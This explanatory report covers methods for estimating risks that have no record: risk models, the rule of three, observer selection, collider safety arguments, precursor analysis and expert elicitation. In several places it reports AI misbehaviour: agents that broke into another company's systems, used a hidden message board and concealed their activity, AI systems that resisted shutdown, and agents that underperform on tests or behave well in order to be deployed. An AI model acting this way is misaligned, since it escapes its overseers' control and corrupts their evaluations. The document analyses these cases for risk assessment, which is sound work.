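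Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term for causes that the modeller has not thought of, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also acknowledge that their choice of scenarios favours attacks that were common in the past. Casper and Mindermann list routes to loss of control besides an AI that fights its overseers. People could release a highly autonomous system on purpose, or AI could gradually gain economic and political influence until people no longer run their institutions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes dangerous systems by their capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence, but warns against treating these as a checklist. A system with little autonomy could still help a person who wants to do harm.

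A reviewer can start by checking which outcomes the total covers. Carlsmith's 5% covers only one kind of catastrophe, so it can only be a lower bound on the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The reviewer can also try to place real incidents, and routes from other assessments, in the model. If an incident doesn't fit anywhere, the model is missing a route. When the leak term is zero, the reviewer can try a few plausible values and see whether the conclusion still holds.

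### Steps that share a cause

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. When experts estimate each step separately, their estimates leave out any dependence between the steps.

Suppose a harm requires six steps, and there are two equally likely worlds: a careless one, in which each step has a probability of 0.8, and a careful one, in which each has a probability of 0.2. Each step's average probability is 0.5, and multiplying the six averages gives 1.6%. But the true probability is about 13%, because the careless world alone contributes half of 0.8⁶.

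War could be a shared cause of this kind. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that conflicts other than those between great powers make people more likely to deploy misaligned systems and give them risky powers, in conditions where mistakes are hard to detect. The paper calls this its most speculative hypothesis, but leaving it out of a model is also an assumption. Carlsmith describes a more direct connection. An AI that wants to be deployed has a reason to behave well in tests, so a harmful propensity combined with capability may make a system more likely to receive access. The three conditions for loss of control are therefore not independent.

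Connections between steps can also lower the overall probability. If early systems misbehave in obvious ways, people may become more careful, which makes the later steps less likely. Carlsmith thinks such warnings would help but doubts they would be enough, partly because more capable systems would be better at avoiding detection.

To find this error, a reviewer should check the exact wording of the questions put to the experts. The experts should have been asked "How likely is step four, given that steps one to three have happened?" rather than just "How likely is step four?" The reviewer can also look for anything that would push several parameters in the same direction. In the cyber models, for example, more criminals would presumably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues do not model that connection. They point out that if AI systems deliberately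 underperform on tests, all the estimates that rely on those tests will be too low.

### Steps that make the risk vanish

Anyone who wants a low probability estimate can get one by dividing the risk into more steps. If an expert gives a step a 70% probability and the modeller splits it in two, the probabilities of the new steps should multiply to 70%, which means about 84% each if they are equal. But people are reluctant to give high probabilities to uncertain events, and the expert may well give each new step 70% again. The combined estimate then falls to 49%, although nobody has learned anything new about the risk.

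The choice of steps can change a risk estimate. For their ransomware model, Murray and colleagues used a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics and left out three because they were optional or already covered by other steps. Including those three, each with a 70% probability of success, would have lowered the overall probability of success from 6.4% to 2.2% and reduced the expected damage accordingly.

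A reviewer should therefore ask of every step whether the harm could happen without it, and whether an earlier step already covers the same failure. The reviewer can also merge neighbouring steps and ask the expert for a single probability. If the expert gives two steps 70% each, which multiply to 49%, but gives the merged step 65%, the answers are inconsistent and the estimate from the separate steps was probably too low.

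Carlsmith warns that using too few premises can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong and make a catastrophe seem more likely than it is. Experts can instead list the things that must go right. If safety depends on six safeguards all working, and each has a 70% chance of working, the probability of at least one failure is 88%. That number is no more trustworthy than the 0.07%, since a single failure may do little harm. An expert who gets 0.07% by one method and 88% by the other should re-examine the steps before reporting a total.

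## Evidence that can stand in for a record

Every step in a risk model needs a number, and when the harm has no observational record, assessors have to estimate that number from other evidence. This evidence can come from the years that have passed without the harm, a theory of how the harm would occur, laboratory experiments, similar harms that do have a record, or precursor events. These sources are prone to different errors, so it helps a great deal to use more than one.

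### Years without the event

Suppose a country has run a certain type of chemical plant for 100 years without a major explosion. If the yearly probability *p* of such an explosion were 10%, the chance of going 100 years without one would be only about 1 in 38,000. With a *p* of 1%, the chance would be 37%, so the record would be unremarkable.

If a harm has not happened in *n* years, the upper limit on its annual probability *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limit comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. A hundred years without the harm give an upper limit of 3% a year (2.95% without the approximation). For short records the rule gives a slightly high limit, such as 30% rather than 26% for ten years.

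The 3% means only that if *p*, the probability of an explosion, were above 3%, a century without an explosion would have been less than 5% likely. It is not an estimate of *p*, because such a century is just as compatible with a probability of one in a billion. It also does not necessarily mean there is a 95% chance that *p* is below 3%, because that depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand.

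*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) applies this reasoning to natural causes of extinction. At a constant extinction rate *μ*, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*), the continuous version of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *Homo sapiens* is 200,000 years old, a cautious estimate, a yearly risk above 1 in 87,000 would have given our species less than a 10% chance of lasting this long, and a risk above 1 in 14,000 less than one chance in a million. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, tightens the 10% limit to 1 in 870,000. The limit covers all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of, so it needs no leak term.

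But this guarantee covers only hazards that have stayed the same or declined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues offer no similar guarantee for nuclear or biological weapons, which our ancestors did not face. A clean record is weaker evidence about a growing hazard. If the yearly probability of an explosion has doubled every ten years, perhaps because the country keeps building plants, the same clean century limits this year's probability only to about 19%. If it has doubled every year, the whole century provides about as much evidence as two clean years at the present level.

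### When nobody would be left to keep the record

A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety if the event would have killed everyone who might have recorded it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates this with an enormous volcanic eruption. Its numbers can be applied to 1,000 imaginary planets, each with a population of early humans. The volcano erupts on half the planets, and only one in ten of the populations there survives. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, 500 without an eruption and 50 with one. If geologists on all 550 search their own rocks, only 9% find traces of an eruption, although the true probability was 50%.

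The record in this example understates the danger by a factor of 5.5, and the factor grows as the event becomes more lethal. If nobody ever survives an eruption, every inhabited planet has no eruptions in its record, however often volcanoes erupt.

Assessors can avoid survivorship bias by using records that do not depend on our own survival. Astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, and the Moon keeps its craters much longer than the Earth does, although Ćirković and colleagues note that the methods available in 2010 could not date enough lunar craters precisely.

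Researchers disagree about how much observer selection affects estimates of human extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled how long early humans took to become capable of studying their own past. If this step could happen by chance at any time, correcting for observer selection loosens their limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. When extinction is very likely, the few populations that reach this step must do so early and therefore have a short history, so our long history is evidence against a very high risk. Our survival would be uninformative only if the step always took a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, which they consider implausible.

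Thomas (2024) goes further in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* and argues that unobservable catastrophes do not bias the historical record at all. One argument for this view is that people are more likely to exist on planets where eruptions are rare, so our existence is itself some evidence that eruptions are rare on ours. Philosophers have not settled whether anyone may use their own existence as evidence in this way. Few assessments depend on the answer, because a pandemic or an AI failure that left survivors would appear in the record, and for any new technology the short record is a much bigger problem than this possible bias.

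### Theory, and the safety of particle colliders

A theory of how a disaster would happen can support far lower limits on its probability than any record could. Physicists relied on such a theory when critics feared that particle colliders, which smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light, might destroy the Earth. They raised the concern about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States, and later about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva.

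Critics worried about three possible disasters. A collision might create a small black hole that swallowed the planet. It might create a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Or it might shift empty space into a lower energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light and leave nothing habitable behind.

The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had already answered the last of these fears in 1983. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years, often with far more energy than a collider can produce, without destroying either.

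The cosmic-ray argument is a good one, but it had two gaps. One was that anything created when a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest flies off at great speed, while two beams that meet head-on can create something slow, which has longer to react with the matter around it. A 1999 analysis that formed a key part of RHIC's safety report addressed this gap using cosmic rays that collide in open space. Any strangelets they made would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. The observed rate of stellar explosions limits how often this can happen, and the analysis put the probability of a dangerous strangelet below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

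The other gap was observer selection, since nobody could be living on an Earth that cosmic rays had destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom addressed this in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), five years after RHIC began running. They argued that if planet-destroying events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, so such events must be rare. They put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Ćirković and colleagues complain that the LHC's 2008 safety study still appealed to the age of the solar system.

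### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure like 2 in a billion is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*. A government wants to know the probability of disaster. Let X mean that the disaster happens and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a report gives one in a billion, there is one chance in a thousand that its argument has a serious flaw, and the risk of disaster if it does is also one in a thousand. The part of the total that comes from a sound argument is about one in a billion. The part that comes from a flawed one is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from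 the possibility that the authors made a mistake.

With the same two assumptions about flaws, other published figures change as follows:

| Probability in the report | Probability after allowing for flaws |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | 9.99% |

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low.

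Ord and colleagues begin with retractions to estimate how often arguments are flawed. They cite a study of biomedical journals, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many other flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the ways an argument can fail into flaws in its theory, model or calculation.

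Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the Earth's age from its heat. He got 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. A model can fail even when the theory is sound. In 1954 the designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test, predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The atmospheric models of the early 1980s also failed, because they did not predict the ozone hole. Calculations can go wrong too. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric.

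RHIC's strangelet argument has about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than 2 in a billion. Different versions of the paper did in fact misstate the probability.

Independent arguments for the same conclusion are the best protection against a flaw in any one of them. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano came close to this in their 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC. They argued that several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate immediately. If that is wrong, the black holes should still be unable to shed their electric charge, so if they were dangerous, the ones that cosmic rays make would already have done harm. If that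 is wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The evidence from stars has the further advantage that people on Earth would have survived to observe the opposite result.

The weak point in the formula is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose that a government would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With a world population of 6.5 billion, that limit allows a probability of about 1.5 in 10 million that the LHC destroys the Earth. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They think it is too bold to assume this without an argument, and conclude that the LHC's safety report should not be the final word on its safety.

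This seems too pessimistic. A flaw in an argument that something is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for RHIC, repairing the argument lowered the upper limit on the risk. And whatever mistakes the safety report contained, a black hole could consume the planet only if several unlikely claims about physics were true. But Ord and colleagues are right that someone should have made this case explicitly.

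The LHC's operating record cannot show that the risk is small either. The collider started up in late 2009, and 17 years without disaster only rule out a risk above about 16% a year. Even that limit ignores the collider's long shutdowns and the fact that nobody would have survived to report a disaster.

Ord and colleagues reject the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They argue that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90% chance that the method is wrong and the published estimate of one in a billion should stand, the estimate still rises to about one in 10 million.

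The problem is different for AI because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes, the proposed probabilities are far from tiny. The formula barely changes an estimate of 10%, but it lowers a very high one. Suppose an argument implies a 99% probability that AI will destroy humanity. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed, and who would put the risk at 5% without the argument, should put it at about 71%.

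### What a laboratory can test

Experimenters can deliberately produce the early steps of a harm, but usually not the last step, because that would cause the harm itself. For example, they can't safely run a test in which people permanently lose control of an AI system.

A positive result shows that a step can happen. According to the news outlet Rudaw, the UN panel's July 2026 report found that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down, which rules out the claim that current systems never do so. But laboratory results are a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs elsewhere, because the experimenter chooses the goal, the tools and the obstacles, often to provoke that behaviour. Similarly, an engineer who loads beams until they break learns how much load a beam can carry, but not how many buildings will collapse in a given year.

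A negative result is weaker evidence than it looks. By the rule of three, an AI agent that behaves well in 300 test runs could still have a failure rate as high as 1% per run. If a company then ran it a million times a day, 10,000 failures a day would be consistent with the test result. This estimate also assumes that the agent behaves the same way outside tests, which is doubtful for systems that can recognise a test.

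Toxicologists give rats increasing doses of a chemical, find the highest dose that does no harm, and traditionally divide it by 100 to set a safe dose for people. They allow one factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than rats, and another because some people are more sensitive than others. The rule is crude, but toxicologists have decades of human cases to check it against. Nobody has a comparable factor for using tests of an AI agent to estimate its risks when it works in a company.

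### Borrowing the record of a similar harm

When a harm has no record, a similar harm may have one that assessors can use. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their upper limits on the yearly risk of human extinction against the record for other mammals. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which implies a yearly risk of about one in a million, well below their limits.

Ord and colleagues needed to know how often risk analysts miscalculate, but found no reliable statistics. They used hospital data instead. Studies suggest that hospital staff make dosing errors with 1–2% of the drugs they give patients. Ord and colleagues reasoned that risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but are unlikely to be thousands of times better, and settled on about one error per thousand simple calculations. The estimate is rough, but they explained how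 the two cases differ and why they expected analysts to make fewer errors, so a reader who disagrees can see which assumptions to challenge.

Analogies more often lack numbers. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares warnings about AI with the warnings of Roger Boisjoly and other engineers before the Challenger disaster. One objection is that the engineers had objective probabilities and people who worry about AI do not. The paper replies that this is a difference of degree, since nobody had run large statistical trials of the shuttle either, and that decision-makers always have to work with imprecise and contested judgements. That is a good reason to listen to a warning, but it does little to show how likely the warning is to be right.

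The choice of comparison can decide the result of an assessment. People who compare advanced AI with earlier software will expect bugs followed by patches, while those who compare it with the arrival of humans among the other apes will expect a much worse outcome for humans. An assessor can at least work through several comparisons and say where each stops fitting.

### What makes a precursor informative

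The Challenger accident is more useful as a lesson about precursor events. After earlier shuttle flights, engineers had found heat damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The night before Challenger's launch, they argued about whether cold weather made the damage worse. They could not tell from the flights with damaged seals, because some had taken off in warm weather and some in cold.

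The pattern became obvious when the presidential commission that investigated the disaster added the flights without damage to the analysis. Of 20 flights with seals at 66°F (19°C) or warmer, three had damage. All four flights at 63°F (17°C) or colder had damage. Challenger took off at 36°F (2°C). The engineers already had data on the precursors, but they needed the flights without damage to see the link to cold.

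A complete count of precursors can yield a probability. For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed reactor incidents by estimating the probability that each would have led to core damage, given what had already failed. Suppose that 1,000 reactor-years produce five incidents, each with a 1% chance of leading to core damage. The estimated frequency of core damage is then 5 × 0.01 ÷ 1,000, or one in 20,000 reactor-years, even though no core has been damaged. This method requires a full list of incidents, a count of operating hours, and a plant model that engineers trust, and AI so far has no equivalent of any of these.

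### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems, with limited immediate consequences. Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called the incident the first real-world case of loss of control. Many called it a "warning shot".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the case in September. The brief drew on disclosures by both companies and on an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The panel found that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they are doing. Its most important conclusion is that success in stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop more capable ones. This conclusion is correct, for the same reason that a clean record is weak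 evidence about a growing hazard.

The February report by Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The panel's September brief seems to contradict this, partly because it defines the term differently. The February report reserves it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, while the brief uses it whenever people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The incident was not a loss of control by the February definition, since people ended it, but it arguably was by the brief's definition, because for weeks nobody was constraining the agents.

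Both statements can therefore be true, but the incident still counts somewhat against the February judgement. The agents showed some of the capabilities that loss of control would require, though not the ability to keep going once people tried to stop them. An assessor who had used the three conditions for loss of control would raise the estimate for capability and leave the estimate that agents could keep going despite efforts to stop them roughly unchanged.

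### The objection that the company failed

*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that the panel misread the case and that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. According to the paper, the developers gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. The paper says that calling this misalignment shifts blame from the company to the model and turns a matter of corporate liability into a technical mystery. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) adds that talk of "rogue" agents could hamper the official inquiries, including those by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

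Considerable evidence supports the view that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that an internal OpenAI team had noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and that the company missed several chances to catch the activity. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concedes in its press release that this view is the default interpretation, but it is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

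Tucker and colleagues are right that the company is responsible for the training as well as the security, but this weakens the incident as evidence less than they suppose. If people ever lose control of an AI system, a company's carelessness may well be part of the reason, so an incident that carelessness made possible is still a precursor. It would stop being informative only if there were good grounds to expect companies to be careful from now on. And if harmful shortcuts really are the logical route for a capable agent with a fixed goal and weak rules, other companies should expect their agents to take them too.

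Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The panel explains that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, yet it also writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues reply that agents produce text that is plausible given their training data and input, and that this text is no evidence of intention. The warning is fair, and an assessor should be wary of any argument that rests on what the agents wrote about their motives, but the break-ins happened regardless of what the text meant.

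Tucker and colleagues hold that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already sufficient grounds for action. The panel discusses liability, but notes that courts would have to decide what caused the harm and what reasonable care means, and that some losses are too large for one firm to cover. The last problem is serious for the harms at issue here, because a catastrophe can cost more than the responsible company is worth.

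Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a middle ground between people who see the incidents as security failures and those who see them as alignment failures. They mention incidents at both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes it harder to blame one company's lapse, but several companies could still have similarly poor security.

### How much one incident can support

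Jackson and Ford report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents were working on the same evaluation and reading one another's messages, so statistically the 700 are much closer to one case than to 700 separate ones.

A single event is weak evidence about a rate. If one such incident happens in a year, the usual 95% range for the underlying rate runs from about one every 40 years to between five and six a year. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, along with a new framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Seven comparable and independent incidents in a year would give a proportionally narrower range of roughly 3 to 14 a year. But these came from one company, which decided what to look for and what to publish, and nobody outside knows how many runs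 passed without trouble. The UN panel notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

The incident can still substantially raise an assessor's confidence in a hypothesis, though it falls far short of proof. Suppose an assessor assigns a 10% probability to the hypothesis that current training methods regularly produce agents that evade control when they can, and thinks an incident like this one was 60% likely by mid-2026 if the hypothesis is true and 30% likely if it is false. Because the incident is twice as likely under the hypothesis, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and the probability rises from 10% to 18%.

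Tucker and colleagues in effect argue that the 60% and the 30% should be nearly equal, because careless security would have produced the incident either way. If they are right, the probability should stay at about 10%. The panel evidently thinks the two numbers are further apart. OpenAI could help settle this by rerunning the same agents in a properly secured copy of the test, with clear rules and a legitimate way to reach the goal. If the agents still cheated, weak rules and missing options could not be the whole explanation.

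## Eliciting probabilities from experts, step by step

Until OpenAI runs that test, the 60% and the 30% are judgements. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for obtaining experts' judgements as probabilities or ranges and combining them. An assessment body could instead let its chair pick the numbers, or let a committee talk until nobody objects.

Four such procedures, or protocols, are well established: Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield framework (SHELF), and Roger Cooke's classical model. They share most of their steps and differ mainly in whether experts discuss their estimates and how the organisers combine the estimates into one.

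### Choosing the experts

Organisers should work out what knowledge they need before they consider whom to invite. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) shows how, using an invented case in which assessors need to know how much bacteria in food imported into Europe multiply before the food reaches the consumer. The organisers draw up a grid of the kinds of knowledge required, the countries and the types of employer. They settle on a trader, a microbiologist, a food scientist, a border inspector and two quality inspectors from processing plants. A panel on AI risk chosen in this way might need people who train models, people who defend computer networks, and people who have run an emergency response, because a risk model for loss of control includes steps that involve each of these activities.

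To find candidates, organisers usually ask the experts they know to suggest others. This can easily fill a panel with people who agree with one another, so EFSA suggests also asking for the names of "counter-experts", who are known to hold opposing views.

Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that researchers have found no correlation between how well people judge uncertain facts and their credentials or peer recommendations. They advise recruiting experts who differ in age, experience and gender as well as in field, as a rough proxy for differences in how they think. One outlier can dominate the average when there are fewer than five experts, while each additional expert beyond about 12 adds very little.

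Candidates also have to declare their interests. *Structured Expert Judgment Findings Informing World Health Organization Foodborne Disease Estimates 2026* (Nane, Hald and colleagues, 2026) describes a large recent example. The World Health Organization wanted to know how much of the illness caused by 40 hazards comes through food, water and other routes. More than 850 people responded to its open call, and the final analysis used estimates from 160 experts. All of them had to declare any financial or professional interests, and the organisers excluded anyone who worked in industry.

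EFSA's hypothetical panel includes people from industry, but the trader may advise the others on transport and storage without giving any numbers. EFSA's reason is that traders may never have measured bacteria. The arrangement would also suit AI companies, whose staff know things about unreleased models that nobody else does. They could explain these to the panel and leave the estimates to people with less at stake.

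A declaration of interests will not catch every source of bias. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, point out that people without a formal conflict of interest still favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Someone who has spent ten years warning about AI, or mocking the warnings, also has a reputation to protect, so it would be sensible for the form to ask about public positions as well as shareholdings.

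### Writing and testing the questions

A question that a clairvoyant could answer may still be hard for an expert if it asks for a quantity the expert doesn't usually think in. In EFSA's example, the risk model needs a growth rate for the bacteria, but inspectors think in levels of contamination. The organisers therefore ask how contaminated a shipment will be on arrival if it crosses the border with 100 bacteria per gram, then divide the answer by 100 to get the growth rate.

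The format depends on whether the answer is a quantity or the probability of a single event. "How many days will pass before a company notices that an AI agent has broken out of its test environment?" asks for a quantity. For this kind of question, the guide by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommends asking four things in this order:

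1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give their range before their best guess because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. Suppose an expert gives a low of 10 days, a high of 40 days, a best guess of 20 days and 60% confidence in the range. To compare this with other experts' answers, the organisers widen the range to 90% confidence by multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives 5 to 50 days. An expert who thinks the wider range misrepresents their view can change it in the next round.

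For a question about a single event, such as "Will AI systems escape human control before 2051?", experts using the IDEA protocol give only a lowest, a highest and a best probability. They do not state their confidence in that range, because it is hard to say what 70% confidence in a degree of belief would mean. Hanea and colleagues recommend using only the best estimate in later calculations. They value the lowest and highest because looking for reasons why the probability might be very low or very high should improve the best estimate, although they concede that researchers have not tested this enough.

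Before the experts see the questions, one or two specialists who will not join the panel should try to answer them. *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, gives an example of what can happen without this check. The Australian Department of Defence wanted to estimate how many aircraft of a new type it would lose. To score the experts, it also wrote ten seed questions, which are questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The university researchers advising the department could not see the questions until they had security clearance. They then noticed that the seed questions asked for ratios while the main questions asked for numbers of aircraft. The experts already had the questions by then, so the organisers had to write five more seed questions in the right format. Any panel that relies on confidential information from AI companies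 could face the same delay.

### Training and private estimates

Most protocols ask for percentiles, which few experts are used to giving. An expert's 5th percentile for a quantity is the value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below. They think the truth is equally likely to be above or below their 50th percentile, and has a 5% chance of being above their 95th. If the expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten true values will fall between their 5th and 95th percentiles.

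In training, experts answer practice questions and then see how many of the true values their ranges contained. The WHO's experts had four short videos and six practice questions, which took at most 45 minutes. Experts whose ranges missed the true value too often were asked to consider wider ones. Most protocols recommend training, but Hanea and colleagues note that the advice comes from good practice rather than formal studies of whether training works.

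Each expert then answers alone and writes down their reasons. All four protocols begin this way, because experts who have heard a prominent colleague's estimate partly copy it. For the WHO, trained interviewers used a common script to interview experts online, and the experts then had two weeks to finish. The software warned them if their shares for food, water and the other routes added up to far more or less than 100%.

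Practitioners disagree about how much experts should read before giving their first estimates. Some send a long summary of the evidence in advance. Hemming and colleagues prefer to withhold it until the discussion, because experts tend to stay close to any number they have just read, even an irrelevant one. For AI, withholding the summary probably makes little difference, since most experts will already have seen other people's probabilities.

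### Discussion and revision

In the IDEA protocol, the experts next see everyone's estimates under code names. A facilitator asks about the highest and lowest estimates, for instance what would have to happen for the highest to be right. The experts then revise their estimates in private and do not have to reach a consensus.

In an example from Hemming and colleagues, a group estimated the density of a coral-eating starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was so high that the group's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three experts, including the outlier, changed their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32, compared with a true density of 0.14.

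In SHELF, the facilitator also asks the group to agree on a single probability distribution. If the experts cannot agree, the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. In Delphi, the experts do not meet. Over several rounds, each expert receives an anonymous summary of the others' answers and revises their own. In Cooke's model, experts may discuss what the questions mean but not their estimates.

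Discussion lets experts share knowledge and catch misreadings, but confident people can win arguments even when they are wrong. For a harm with no observational record, discussion still seems worth that risk, because the evidence comes from several fields and hardly anyone knows all of it. Requiring consensus is harder to justify. Soares and colleagues warn that it can make the final range artificially narrow. A minister would then underestimate how uncertain the experts are.

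| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF | Cooke's classical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Anonymous written feedback over several rounds | One discussion between two private rounds | Discussion led by a facilitator | None about the estimates |
| Weighting | Equal, in EFSA's version | Usually equal | None, because the group agrees on one answer | By score on seed questions |
| Main costs | Little of the experts' time, but some drop out | Two to six weeks, possibly all by email | A workshop and a skilled facilitator | Interviews or a workshop, and at least ten seed questions per discipline |
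| Suits | Large panels, or experts without a common language | Scattered experts and a modest budget | Several disciplines with little evidence | Quantities for which good seed questions exist |

Delphi can also help when a decision needs broad support, because it can include many participants. Its weakness is that nobody can tell whether an expert spent an hour or five minutes on the questionnaire. SHELF works best with about six to ten people who each know part of the answer. Soares and colleagues advise against consensus methods when the purpose is to decide which research to fund, since the research should settle the experts' disagreements. They also advise against Cooke's model when there is little time to train the experts.

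Organisers can combine protocols, as the Australian defence study did with IDEA's discussion and Cooke's weights. An assessment body working on AI could similarly use IDEA for one-off events and Cooke's weights for the quantities in the risk model. If it has too little time for that, it could use a semi-formal method, which EFSA's training courses also cover (Sahlin, 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*).

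### How Cooke scores an expert

Cooke's model gives more weight to experts who do well on the seed questions. The best seed questions ask for predictions in the same field as the main questions. If the panel has to estimate how long a company will take to notice an escaped agent, the organisers might ask about detection times that a security firm will publish next month. In practice, they usually have to ask instead about facts that the experts are unlikely to know. All 41 of the WHO's seed questions were about such facts, and each panel received 13.

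Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals: below the 5th, from the 5th to the 50th, from the 50th to the 95th, and above the 95th. If an expert is perfectly calibrated, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values will fall in these intervals over many questions. The organisers count how many true values fell in each interval and measure how far the results differ from those percentages.

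Suppose there are ten seed questions. Expert A's four intervals contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 of the true values, and Expert B's contain 4, 2, 1 and 3. Seven of the ten true values therefore lie outside B's 90% ranges, while a calibrated expert would expect only one to do so.

The measure of mismatch is called relative information. If *s* is the share of true values observed in an interval and *p* is the expected share, then

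*I* = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄)

An empty interval contributes zero. If the observed shares match the expected ones exactly, *I* is zero, and it grows as they diverge. For Expert A,

*I* = 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0 = 0.069 − 0.047 + 0.053 = 0.075

For Expert B the same calculation gives about 1.06.

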